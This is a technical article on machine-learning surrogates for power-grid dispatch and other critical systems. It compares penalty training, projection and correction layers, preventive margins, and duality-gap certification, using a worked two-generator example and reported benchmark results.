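# Constraint-preserving AI analysis of critical systems

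## What it means for an analysis to preserve constraints

Power grids, water networks, aircraft and chemical plants run within explicit limits. For example, a grid's generation has to match demand, its lines can carry only so much power, and a chemical reactor has to stay below a certain temperature. These systems are critical because their failure endangers people or essential services. Engineers have long analysed them with simulators and optimisation programs, which include the limits in the problem and usually report failure when they cannot meet them. Machine-learning models now do some of this work far faster, but they learn from examples and can return an answer that breaks a limit yet looks like any other. Constraint-preserving AI analysis aims to keep the speed while avoiding such answers.

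"Constraint-preserving analysis" has no settled definition. Machine-learning researchers write about hard-constrained networks, optimisation specialists about feasible proxies, and control engineers about shielded policies. These terms overlap in meaning but are not equivalent. A usable definition must specify what counts as an analysis, what counts as a constraint, and how strong a guarantee "preserve" implies. Most of the confusion is about the last of these.

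### Analysis and control

An analysis produces information for a person or another program, whereas a controller acts on the equipment directly. An analysis may predict the flows on a grid's lines, screen a list of possible equipment failures for the dangerous ones, propose generator settings, or write a recommendation. A person or program can still check the result before it affects the equipment, and some developers rely on this. *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2021), which trains a fast model of a grid operator's dispatch calculation, presents the model as an additional tool for assessing risk, not as a replacement for the software that clears the market.

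The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for the owners of plants and networks. The guidance describes language models as a support for decisions, and AI agents as software that can also initiate actions by itself.

The border between advice and action shifts in practice. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes generative AI as moving from advice to action, and measures autonomy on six dimensions, including "commitment authority", the power to commit to a decision without a human. If an operator accepts a proposed setting every five minutes, day and night, without looking at it, the AI is in effect making the decision.

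### A town with two generators

A small invented case shows most of what can go wrong. A town needs 110 MW. A cheap remote generator supplies it through a line rated at 70 MW, and a more expensive local generator can produce up to 60 MW. The example ignores losses and assumes the line is the only limit on the remote generator. An acceptable answer is a pair of outputs that add up to 110 MW, with the remote output between 0 and 70 MW and the local output between 0 and 60 MW. The remote generator can therefore run anywhere from 50 to 70 MW, with the local one supplying the rest, and the cheapest choice is 70 MW remote and 40 MW local.

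A trained model outputs 78 and 40 MW. The total is 118 MW, 8 MW more than the town uses, and the line carries 8 MW more than its rating, so one wrong number breaks two constraints. The answer doesn't look bad by the usual measure of prediction error, since the local figure is exact and the remote one is about 11% off.

### Kinds of constraint

Some constraints are laws of physics, such as Kirchhoff's current law, which requires the current flowing into any point of a circuit to equal the current flowing out. *KCLNet* (Dogoulis, Tit and Cordy, 2025) applies this law to each bus of a grid, which is a node where lines, generators or loads connect. The net power entering the network at a bus must equal the sum of the flows on its lines. A real grid cannot break this law, but a model's answer can, and it then describes a state that the grid will never be in. The 118 MW of supply against 110 MW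 of demand is one such state. On a real network, the surplus would speed up the generators until automatic controls cut their output, and the grid would settle into a state that the model did not predict.

Operating limits are different because equipment can exceed them, though doing so can damage it. The 70 MW line can carry 78 MW for a while, but it heats up and sags. Generators have minimum and maximum outputs, and buses have a permitted voltage range. For process plants, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) lists limits on temperature, concentration, and emissions, as well as inventory and valve capacities.

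Grid operators also apply the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep operating securely after the loss of any single component. The town fails this criterion because, if the line trips, the local generator can supply at most 60 of the 110 MW under any settings. The criterion also makes the problem much larger, since the limits must hold for the intact grid and after each possible loss.

Some rules apply over time. If the local generator was producing 25 MW five minutes ago and can increase its output by only 10 MW in five minutes, it cannot be producing 40 MW now, even though 40 MW is within its output limit. A model that covers only a single moment cannot express this rule. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on how far a neural network's answers can exceed a grid's limits, but leaves such ramping limits to future work.

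Procedural rules govern who may do what, and in what order. For example, nobody may energise a line while a crew is working on it, and a certain switching step may need a second person's approval. These rules are often written in manuals, and a program can check them only after someone has turned them into a specification, a statement that a machine can evaluate.

The terms "hard constraint" and "soft constraint" mean different things in different fields. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes their meaning in optimisation, where a solution must satisfy a hard constraint, while a soft constraint is a preference it may violate at a penalty. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026), violating a hard constraint means physical failure of the vehicle,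 while the soft constraints define its operating envelope. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the terms to describe the method. For them, a soft constraint is encouraged by a penalty during training but may not hold afterwards, while a hard constraint is enforced by the method on every output, under stated assumptions.

The meanings can conflict in a single problem. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, notes that US grid operators treat the thermal limits of lines as soft, so their dispatch programs can exceed a limit by incurring a high penalty. A surrogate, a trained model that stands in for the slower program, could then enforce every constraint exactly as the operator wrote it and still return a flow of 78 MW on the 70 MW line.

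Dai and colleagues distinguish semantic constraints from structural ones. Semantic constraints govern the content of an output, including its attributes, labels, preferences, and fairness criteria. Structural constraints govern whether the output is feasible at all, and they include conservation of flow, capacity limits, stability, and integrality (a generator is either on or off). Breaking a semantic constraint makes the answer worse, while breaking a structural one produces an action that nobody can carry out or certify as safe. For example, a language model's memo on the two generators might have to meet a semantic constraint to use plain English and quote figures in megawatts, and a structural constraint that its two figures add up to 110. Dai and colleagues warn against handling structural constraints with tools suited to semantic ones, such as prompts, because a prompt does not enforce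 anything.

Procedural rules are hard to classify in this scheme. It is physically possible to energise a line with a crew on it, but a plan that includes that step is forbidden, not just poorly worded, so it makes more sense to treat such rules as structural.

### Optimal power flow and its fast substitutes

The two-generator problem is a miniature of optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within a grid's physical limits. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, write out both of its standard forms. In the nonlinear form, called AC, generation minus demand at each bus i has to equal

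Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ),

where V is the voltage magnitude at a bus, θᵢⱼ the difference in voltage angle between buses i and j, and G and B are constants that describe the network. That equation covers active power, the kind that does work. A companion equation, with sine and cosine exchanged and one sign changed, covers reactive power, which swings back and forth between equipment and network and largely determines the voltages. Around these equations stand limits on each generator's active and reactive output, on each bus's voltage, on the angle across each line and on the total power that each line carries.

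The linear form, called DC for historical reasons, drops most of this. It fixes every voltage magnitude at its base value, 1.0 per unit (pu), assumes small angle differences and neglects line resistance. The flow on a line becomes Bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ), a linear function of the angles, and its limit becomes a simple pair of inequalities. Solvers handle this form quickly. The AC problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case of it efficiently, and Liu and colleagues remark that operators often fall back on the DC version and lose some accuracy. An answer that provably meets every DC constraint may therefore still break the AC ones.

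Grid operators such as MISO, in the American Midwest, and PJM, in the mid-Atlantic states, run their dispatch every five minutes and need each solution in well under a minute. Their solvers are fast enough for this, but simulating many different wind and demand conditions takes much longer. A single risk simulation can take up to 45 minutes, according to *AI4OPT* (2023), which is too slow for a decision due in five minutes. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) describes batches of tens or hundreds of thousands of similar problems, and attributes the limited use of surrogates to their lack of strong worst-case guarantees.

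Giraud and colleagues tested a surrogate that predicts the voltage at every bus. On grids of 57 to 793 buses, it ran at 6,780 to 60,397 times the speed of a conventional AC solver. A surrogate that predicts only generator settings, and leaves a power-flow program to compute the rest of the grid's state, ran at 40 to 140 times the solver's speed.

Many of these surrogates are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned constants, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), to each result z. This function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The last layer usually skips this step and returns the weighted sum directly. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. This simple structure makes proofs about the network possible, but none of the network's operations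 represents a line rating.

One ReLU is enough to solve the two-generator problem exactly. For a demand of d megawatts, up to the 130 MW that the town can get from both plants, the cheapest local output is max(0, d − 70), and the remote plant supplies the remainder, d − max(0, d − 70). Suppose that training fits the two outputs separately and places the kink correctly at 70 for the local plant but at 78 for the remote one. At a demand of 110 MW, this network proposes 110 − 32 = 78 MW from the remote plant and 40 MW from the local one, which is the faulty answer above. It makes no error at any demand up to 70 MW.

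### The condition, and weaker versions of it

Write x for an input, such as the demand at every bus, and f(x) for the model's answer. Write F(x) for the feasible set, all the answers that meet every constraint for that input. An analysis preserves the constraints, in the full sense, if

f(x) ∈ F(x) for every x in X,

where X is a stated set of inputs. Giraud and colleagues use nearly this condition, with a single feasible set F, and *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) has the version in which the set depends on the input. The dependence matters for grids. At 110 MW of demand the town's remote plant may run between 50 and 70 MW; at 90 MW of demand the range is 30 to 70.

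What the condition guarantees depends on how X and F(x) are defined. X may be narrow. Giraud and colleagues verify their networks for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, so the claim does not cover a cold evening at 105%. F(x) may omit some constraints, as the DC form omits those on voltage. F(x) may also be empty. No pair of outputs can serve the town when demand is 140 MW, and if F includes N-1 security, F(x) is empty for every demand above 60 MW. No model can satisfy the condition in these cases, and the best it can do is report that no acceptable answer exists.

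The claim that a model "respects" or "satisfies" constraints often means something weaker than the condition. The faulty network, with its kink at 78 MW, shows how much the two meanings differ.

| Sense of "preserve" | What it supports in the two-generator case |
|---|---|
| Penalised in training | The training procedure discouraged overloads. No claim about any particular answer follows. |
| Met on a test set | In 1,000 test cases, all with demand below 70 MW, no overload occurred. |
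| Met with a stated probability | If demand stays at or below 70 MW on 98% of days, the limits hold on 98% of days, for as long as that pattern lasts. |
| Violated by at most a proven amount | For every demand from 0 to 130 MW, the overload is at most 8 MW. |
| Met always | For every demand from 0 to 70 MW, all limits hold. From 0 to 130 MW this is false. |

These have no simple ranking. The 98% figure doesn't show how bad the other 2% of days are, and the 8 MW bound doesn't show how often the line is overloaded. Which is more useful depends on the equipment, since an 8 MW overload may be harmless for ten minutes on one line but trip the protection on another. The survey of process plants similarly distinguishes statistical safety, where constraints hold in expectation, from hard safety, where they hold at every time step. Under statistical safety, a tank whose level is acceptable on average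 can still overflow. The survey says that plants typically need hard safety.

The largest violation found in testing can be far smaller than the lowest upper bound that can be proved. Giraud and colleagues trained a network with penalties to predict generator settings for a 793-bus grid. In 5,000 test cases, its largest violation of the generators' active-power limits was 0.00 pu. The lowest upper bound their verification software could prove over the whole input range was 38.86 pu. The true maximum is somewhere between the two figures, since the software ran under a time limit and some of its bounds are loose. The test result alone could not rule out large violations elsewhere in the input range.

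A test also has to measure constraint violations directly. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, linear regression on a 300-bus DC problem came within 0.003% of the optimal cost on average but still broke network limits, because generating a megawatt in the wrong place can leave the total cost almost unchanged while shifting the flow on every line nearby. Some methods appeared to beat the optimum, because an answer that ignores a limit is often cheaper than any answer that respects it.

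### Why a training penalty guarantees nothing

The most common way to account for constraints when training a model is to add a penalty to the training objective. For their baseline networks, Giraud and colleagues square the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, average the squares over all components of that type, multiply by a weight, and add the result to the ordinary prediction error. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this sum. This method needs no special architecture and works for nearly any constraint that can be written as a formula.

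Suppose every training case for the town had a demand below 70 MW. The faulty network's output is correct for all of them, so the penalty is zero in each. Raising the penalty's weight a thousandfold changes nothing, because the weight multiplies zero, and the kink stays at 78 MW. The overload then occurs on the first evening that demand reaches 110 MW.

Adding hard cases to the training data helps but does not eliminate overloads. If 10 cases in 1,000 produce an 8 MW overload, the average overload is only 0.08 MW, and training uses only such averages. The same weights also determine the outputs for all the cases. Suppose that fitting the other cases pulls the remote output r for this one towards 78 MW, with a squared penalty for moving away. If exceeding 70 MW adds a squared penalty of weight λ, training minimises (r − 78)² + λ(r − 70)² for r above 70, and the minimum leaves an overload of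 8/(1 + λ) MW. The overload is 4 MW at a weight of 1 and 0.8 MW at a weight of 9, and no finite weight reduces it to zero. *ENFORCE* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma, in which too small a weight leaves systematic violations and too large a weight worsens the fit to the data.

In this calculation, penalizing the violation itself instead of its square can bring the violation to zero, at a weight of 16. Van Hentenryck reviews a method of this kind that also raises each weight after every round in proportion to the average remaining violation. The method reduces violations, sometimes substantially, but he writes that on unseen cases the trained model still "almost always violates constraints". This is because any penalty, however effective, shapes the answers to the training cases, whereas the condition covers every input in X.

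Liu and colleagues compared a plain network with a penalised one on three test grids, using 1,000 test cases for each. To score a network, they took the worst violation of each type in every test case, averaged each type over the cases and added the averages.

| Problem | Plain network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| DC, 118 buses | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| DC, 300 buses | 0.991 | 0.550 |
| AC, 118 buses | 0.076 | 0.078 |
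| AC, 300 buses | 0.451 | 0.686 |

On the two larger grids, the penalty clearly helped with the linear problem but had no effect or made results worse with the nonlinear one. In the nonlinear problem on the 118-bus grid, it reduced violations of reactive-power limits but increased violations of voltage limits. None of the four penalised scores was zero. Liu and colleagues trained all methods under a common protocol without tuning each one exhaustively, so choosing the weights more carefully might improve the results.

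They then tested the trained 118-bus networks, without retraining, on a heavily loaded and congested version of the same grid. The plain AC network's prediction error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%, and the penalised networks broke limits by about as much as the plain ones. The test is harsh because the congested version has different operating limits as well as higher loads, and the penalised networks had been trained to respect the old limits. But operators also change limits, and a grid has the least slack to absorb an error when it is heavily loaded.

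Small constraint violations may also compound when a model takes each predicted state as its next input, so that a long run ends in physically implausible states. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) attributes this weakness to penalty-trained models that satisfy the physics only on average.

Dogoulis and colleagues tested what happens when a grid loses a line. They kept all such cases out of the training data, then removed one line at random from a 118-bus grid. For a model trained with a physics penalty, the average squared mismatch in Kirchhoff's current law rose from 0.327 to 0.845. On a 14-bus grid, the same model's mismatch fell from 1.933 to 1.629, but the penalty did not bring the mismatch near zero on either grid. Their own model ends in a layer that replaces the predicted flows with the nearest ones that obey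 the law, and its mismatch stayed at zero, up to rounding, with or without the missing line. The layer enforces only the current law, so it would correct the town's 118 MW but could still leave the line above 70.

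## Building linear and convex limits into the model

With a penalty, whether the limits hold depends on training. Engineers can instead build the model so that its last step can return only feasible answers. The condition f(x) ∈ F(x) then holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Because this guarantee does not depend on what the network learned, engineers do not have to search the outputs for violations or prove anything about the weights, and they can retrain the network without losing the guarantee.

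Many models have simple limits built in. A sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so multiplying its output by 70 always keeps the remote plant's output within the 70 MW limit of the town's line. A softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so multiplying the shares by 110 gives outputs that always add up to the 110 MW demand. Meeting both constraints at once is harder, because a softmax can give the remote plant 90% of the load, which puts 99 MW on the 70 MW line.

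In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) tested how a model with built-in limits behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on 50 points of a curve between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them from −2 to 2, with limits that changed along the range. The plain network broke a limit by as much as 3.16, and the network penalised during training for breaking limits did so by as much as 3.70. The network with built-in limits broke none, and its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the plain network. Some of that gain comes from the information the limits give about where the curve can go.

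The methods below need a convex feasible set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Linear limits always define such a set, so the methods apply to the town and to the DC form of optimal power flow. The AC equations do not define a convex set, so they need other methods.

### Predicting some variables and computing the rest

An equality constraint removes an unknown. In the town, the network can predict only the remote output r, and the local output is then d − r, where d is demand, so the total always equals demand. The faulty model's remote output of 78 MW now gives a local output of 32 MW instead of 40. The local plant's limits become limits on r, which must lie between max(0, d − 60) and min(70, d). At a demand of 110 MW, this range is 50 to 70 MW, and clipping 78 to it gives 70 MW remote and 40 MW local. Clipping r and then subtracting it from d gives a feasible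 answer at every demand from 0 to 130 MW.

On a larger grid, the network predicts all generator outputs but one, the balance equation gives the last output, and the remaining linear equations give the angles and line flows. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2021) uses this design. The equations hold, but the last generator's output has to offset the errors in all the predictions. If 49 predictions are each 1 MW too low, the fiftieth generator has to produce 49 MW more than planned. Clipping also no longer repairs the remaining limit violations, because each line's flow depends on many generators.

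A fixed choice of which variable to compute can also fail for some inputs. Min and Azizan give the constraint x·f₁ + (x − 1)·f₂ = 1 for a model with two outputs. It fixes f₂ at −1 when x = 0 and f₁ at 1 when x = 1, so the network cannot freely predict either output for all inputs. A grid has a similar problem if the generator meant to make up the difference is out of service.

### Projection as a layer

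Projection replaces an infeasible answer with the nearest point of the feasible set. It has to treat the constraints together, as the town example shows. The faulty answer of 78 and 40 MW is 8 MW too high in total. Subtracting 4 MW from each plant restores the balance at 74 and 36 MW, but the line is still 4 MW over its rating. Clipping the remote plant's output to 70 MW then brings the line within its rating but leaves the town 4 MW short.

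The true projection minimises (r − 78)² + (l − 40)², where l is the local output, subject to r + l = 110 and r between 50 and 70. Replacing l with 110 − r turns the sum into (r − 78)² + (70 − r)². This is smallest at r = 74 and grows on either side, so the best permitted value of r is 70, which makes the projection 70 and 40 MW. This is also the cheapest dispatch, but partly by luck. A raw answer of 60 and 58 MW has the same surplus, and its projection, 56 and 54 MW, is feasible but uses more of the expensive plant than necessary.

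With hundreds of variables, a program has to find the nearest point. Amos and Kolter introduced OptNet in 2017, a network layer whose output is the solution of an optimisation problem. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) writes the general problem as

minimise ½ zᵀPz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Cz ≤ d.

The earlier layers supply the coefficients, and the optimization layer returns the z that minimizes the objective within the limits. If P is the identity matrix and q is -u, where u is the raw answer, the objective equals half the squared distance between z and u, up to a constant, so the layer projects u onto the set of allowed values.

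Training through this layer requires the derivatives of z with respect to u. At the optimum, z and the multipliers of the constraints satisfy a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Differentiating those equations gives a linear system whose solution contains the derivatives, so the training program does not have to differentiate through the solver's steps. *Elastic ODYN* (2026) describes CVXPYLayers as extending this idea from quadratic to general convex problems.

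However, the derivatives can vanish. Raw remote outputs of 77.9 and 78.1 MW both project to 70 and 40 MW. If the right answer were 65 and 45, perhaps because the remote plant's fuel had become expensive, training on this case would give the network no signal to change its output. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, call this gradient saturation. Their layer fixes an anchor point strictly inside the feasible set, draws a ray from it through the raw answer, and places the output on that ray, closer to the boundary the further out the raw answer is. Different raw answers then give different outputs, so the gradient does not vanish. But the output never quite reaches the boundary, where the cheapest dispatch often is, so the town would get something like 69.9 MW from the remote plant instead of 70.

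### A formula in place of a solver

HardNet avoids running a solver inside the network. It covers constraints of the form bˡ(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ bᵘ(x), where an equality has the same lower and upper bound. From a raw answer u, it computes

y = u + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − Au) − ReLU(Au − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The bracket contains the amount by which each row of constraints falls below its lower bound or exceeds its upper bound, and A⁺ converts those amounts into changes in the outputs. For the town at 110 MW, one row holds r + l at 110 and the other keeps r between 50 and 70. The faulty answer gives r + l = 118 and r = 78, so both rows are 8 MW too high. Reducing the remote plant's output by 8 MW and leaving the local plant's unchanged corrects both rows, which again gives r = 70 and l = 40.

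The formula moves each violated row exactly to its bound and keeps the value of every satisfied row, so its result isn't always the nearest feasible point. From a raw answer of 30 and 30 MW, it returns 50 and 60 MW, whereas the nearest feasible answer, 55 and 55 MW, costs less.

Min and Azizan prove a universal-approximation theorem for the formula. Suppose the inputs form a closed and bounded set and A varies continuously with them. If plain networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, then networks ending in this layer can do the same for every function in the class that meets the constraints. The proof uses the fact that the target function already meets the constraints, so a raw answer close to it can violate them only slightly and needs only a small correction. The theorem shows that a good network exists, but training may not find it.

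The formula works only if a feasible answer exists and the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can't have more rows than outputs. The town has three rows (balance, remote limit and local limit) and two outputs, and it fits only because the local limit can be folded into the range for r. If a designer left the local limit out, the raw answer of 30 and 30 would become 30 and 80, which is 20 MW more than the local plant can produce. Real grids have far more limits than generators. One test grid in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck) has 260 generators and 1,991 lines, and each line limit needs a row. *CAffNet* describes a later design with a trainable correction layer and reports the same kind of guarantee for any number of linear constraints.

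Min and Azizan's main optimisation test was a random problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, the most constraints the formula allows. HardNet had no violations and reached an objective of −14.10, 1.3% worse than the conventional solver's −14.28. It took 6.7 ms on the test set, compared with 1,182 ms for the solver. A plain network reached an objective of −27.43, far below the solver's value, by breaking every equality. Training took 1,344 seconds for HardNet and 78 seconds for the plain network.

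### Correcting one limit at a time

Repeating the two failed repairs from the town works, but slowly. Starting from 70 and 36 MW, sharing the 4 MW shortfall gives 72 and 38, and clipping then gives 70 and 38. The shortfall halves each round and is below 0.01 MW after ten rounds, but it never reaches zero.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-SKM-Net*, speed this up by dealing with the equalities first. Their layer works in these steps:

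1. It moves the raw answer to the nearest point that meets all the equalities. For the town, that is 74 and 36 MW.
2. It restricts all further movement to directions that keep the equalities true. The town has one such direction, raising one plant by as much as it lowers the other. On a grid whose layout stays fixed, the program can compute these directions once and store them.
3. It draws a random handful of inequalities, finds the one that the current answer breaks most, and moves just far enough to satisfy it. This is the Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin method, and the layer repeats it until the answer is within tolerance.

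The town needs one such move, 4 MW from the remote plant to the local one. A large grid needs many, because relieving one line can overload another. Zhu and colleagues prove that the distance from the raw answer to the result is, on average, at most √5 (about 2.2) times the distance from the raw answer to the nearest feasible point, so a good raw prediction stays good after correction.

The layer was tested on a 118-bus DC problem, both added to an already trained network and included during training. DC3, an earlier method by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, computes some variables from the equality constraints, then uses gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequality constraints.

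| Method | Time per case | Largest cost gap | Largest equality violation | Largest inequality violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver (pandapower) | 141.08 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain network | 0.29 ms | 0.035% | 0.2997 | 0.0006 |
| DC3 | 52.15 ms | 0.0026% | 0 | 0.0004 |
| T-SKM-Net, added afterwards | 4.27 ms | 0.0025% | 0 | 0 |
| T-SKM-Net, trained with a penalty | 5.25 ms | 0.0008% | 0 | 0 |

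The reported zeros mean that any violations are within a tolerance of 0.001. If the quantities are in per unit on the usual base of 100 MW, that is 0.1 MW, which hardly matters to a power line. But DC3's worst inequality violation is also within this tolerance, so the method's clear advantage over DC3 here is its tenfold speedup. The guarantee is also weaker than HardNet's. The equalities hold at every step, but the inequalities hold only once the iterations have converged, and a real-time system may have to stop them early.

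### Leaving room for error before training

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues used a different method, which they call preventive learning. They tighten the limits before training so that a prediction can miss its target and still stay within the real limits. If the town's network learns from examples with a line limit of 66 MW, its prediction can be 4 MW too high without overloading the line.

The method first removes limits that can never bind and eliminates the equalities. It then looks for the largest margin that still leaves a feasible answer for every input in the stated range. Next, it uses an integer program that describes the network exactly to determine how large the network must be for its worst error to stay below that margin. This step yields a network whose answers are guaranteed to be feasible but may be expensive. A final training stage searches for inputs that cause violations,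 adds them to the data and retrains, which lowers the cost while keeping the guarantee. On DC problems with 30, 118 and 300 buses, the resulting networks were feasible in every test case, produced answers that cost less than 0.19% more than the optimum, and ran up to 228 times as fast as a conventional solver.

This method adds no delay because it doesn't correct the network's answer at run time. But the guarantee depends on a calculation of the network's worst error, and the limits must leave room for that error. At a demand of 120 MW, the town's remote plant can run between 60 and 70 MW, so a network aiming for 65 can be off by 5 MW either way. At 130 MW, the plant has to run at exactly 70, which leaves no margin. The margin also costs money, because a network that aims for 66 MW when the plant could run at 70 leaves 4 MW of cheap power unused.

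### When no feasible answer exists

A layer that can return only feasible answers cannot return anything when no feasible answer exists, as happens for the town at 140 MW. OptNet and CVXPYLayers assume that the problem is feasible. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that a layer built on OptNet's solver library can return undefined values when the rows of the equality-constraint matrix A are linearly dependent, and that an attacker can craft inputs that cause this.

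When no feasible answer exists, HardNet's formula still returns ordinary numbers and gives no warning. At a demand of 140 MW, r has a lower bound of 80 and an upper bound of 70. Given a raw answer of 70 and 60 MW, the formula returns 80 and 60 MW. The total matches demand, but the line is 10 MW over its rating.

Newer layers allow violations but penalise them. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) adds a weighted violation term to the layer's own optimisation problem. If a feasible answer exists and the weight is large enough, the term does not change the solution. If none exists, then under mild conditions the layer returns the answer with the lowest objective value among those with the smallest possible violation. *Elastic ODYN* presents a layer of this type whose derivatives stay defined in both cases, so training can continue.

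The smallest violation may not be the one an operator would choose. Running the plants at 80 and 60 MW violates the limits by 10 MW in total, and so does running them at 70 and 60 MW and leaving 10 MW of demand unmet. The second option costs less, so the layer would return it, though an operator might well prefer a short overload to a blackout. Even with these layers, someone has to check whether the violation is zero before using the answer.

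The experiments provide little evidence about such cases. Min and Azizan chose the limits in their optimisation test so that every input had a feasible answer. In a DC test with changing demand, Schneider and Kuhn moved extreme load levels back towards normal until a feasible answer existed. These choices are reasonable for comparing layers, but operators most need a reliable answer when the grid is overloaded.

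### What projection costs in time

The time to solve a quadratic program with a standard interior-point method can grow with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables can make it take eight times as long. For this reason, *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) describes OptNet layers as potentially intractable beyond about 100 variables. Training adds to the time because the layer solves a quadratic program for each example in every round.

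Schneider and Kuhn compared exact projection with their own layer and RAYEN, an earlier method based on rays, on a 118-bus DC problem with fixed demand and changing costs. Exact projection took 2,821 ms at inference and 7,473 seconds to train. Their layer took 0.85 ms at inference and RAYEN took 0.68 ms, and both trained in under four seconds. The relative cost gap was 0.03 for both, compared with 0.01 for exact projection.

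Speed claims also depend on which solver is used for comparison. Zhu and colleagues ran a second test on quadratic problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and up to 150 inequalities. With 150 inequalities, OptNet took 560 ms and T-SKM-Net took at most 1.8 ms. But OSQP, an ordinary solver well suited to such problems, took 1.2 ms. It reached an objective of −12.67, while both network methods stayed near −10.2, about 19% worse. Its largest constraint violation was 0.001, so there was no reason to use a network on that problem. Surrogates are more useful when problems are slow to solve or an operator has a very large number of them.

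### Feasible but expensive

A feasible answer can still be more expensive than necessary. Suppose the town's remote plant costs $20 per megawatt-hour and the local plant $50. A model that runs the local plant at its full 60 MW whenever demand exceeds 60 MW never breaks a limit. At a demand of 110 MW, its dispatch costs $4,000 an hour, while the cheapest feasible dispatch costs $3,400.

Trained layers can do much worse. Schneider and Kuhn tested flows through small artificial transport networks with 8 and 12 nodes. Their layer and RAYEN had relative cost gaps between 1.08 and 1.52, so their feasible answers cost more than twice the optimum. Exact projection had gaps of 0.10 and 0.06. The fast layers had stayed close to the optimum on the 118-bus grid, and checking feasibility would not have revealed the much larger gaps here.

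Training causes part of the problem. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and Azizan, 2026) points out that a correction applied only after training may move the network's answer to a poor solution, because training optimised the uncorrected answer. Keeping the correction layer active during training avoids this, though Zhu and colleagues gained little from doing so on the 118-bus grid and often switch the layer on only for the last 10% to 20% of training. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) identifies overfitting as a separate risk, since the network may learn complicated internal patterns that satisfy the constraints only after projection. One remedy it suggests is dropout, which switches off random units during training.

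A small average cost gap can also hide rare failures. According to Klamkin and colleagues, earlier analyses found surrogates with average gaps under 1% but worst-case gaps above 100%, on inputs from the same range as the training data.

### Certifying the cost of each answer

Klamkin and colleagues deal with this by having a second network estimate a lower bound on the optimal cost. The bound comes from linear-programming duality, which the town example illustrates. Any price per megawatt-hour gives a bound. At $49, for example, 110 MW would cost $5,390 an hour. The real cost can be lower only because the remote plant produces at $20, which saves $29 on each of at most 70 MW, or at most $2,030 in total. The local plant costs more than $49, so it saves nothing. Every feasible dispatch therefore costs at least $3,360 an hour. The best price, $50, gives a bound of $3,400, which is exactly the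 optimum.

Suppose one network proposes 69 and 41 MW, which costs $3,430, and the other proposes the price of $49. The difference between the cost and the bound is the duality gap, here $70 or 2.1% of the bound. This shows, without knowing the optimum, that the cost can't be more than 2.1% above it. The user sets a tolerance in advance. If the gap is within it, the program returns the network's answer. Otherwise it calls a conventional solver. At a tolerance of 2%, the solver would run here, although the cost is only 0.9% above the optimum. With a better price guess of $49.50, the gap would be 1.5% and the program would accept the same answer.

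The bound is valid only if both predictions are feasible. A repair called proportional response balances the grid. If total generation is too low, every generator moves the same fraction of the way to its maximum, and if it is too high, every generator moves the same fraction of the way to its minimum. At 60 and 40 MW, the town's plants are 10 MW short and can add 30 MW between them, so each moves a third of the way to its maximum, reaching 63.3 and 46.7 MW. This takes a few arithmetic operations per generator, far fewer than an exact projection needs. Other simple formulas complete the predicted prices into a valid dual solution. The two networks train together to minimize the duality gap, so they need no solved examples.

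Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on three grids based on the European transmission system, with 240,000 demand cases for each. The speedups below are for networks trained towards a 1% tolerance.

| Grid | Solver alone | Networks alone | Speedup at 0.5% tolerance | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
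| 9,241 buses | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The solver times assume that the work divides perfectly among 24 processors, which favours the solver, while the networks ran on a high-end graphics card. The speedup depends sharply on the tolerance. It is 1.9 in the first row because the networks were trained for a 1% tolerance, so at 0.5% the solver had to handle roughly half the cases. Networks trained just to minimise the gap reached a speedup of 168 on the same grid at 0.5%, but only 589 at 1%.

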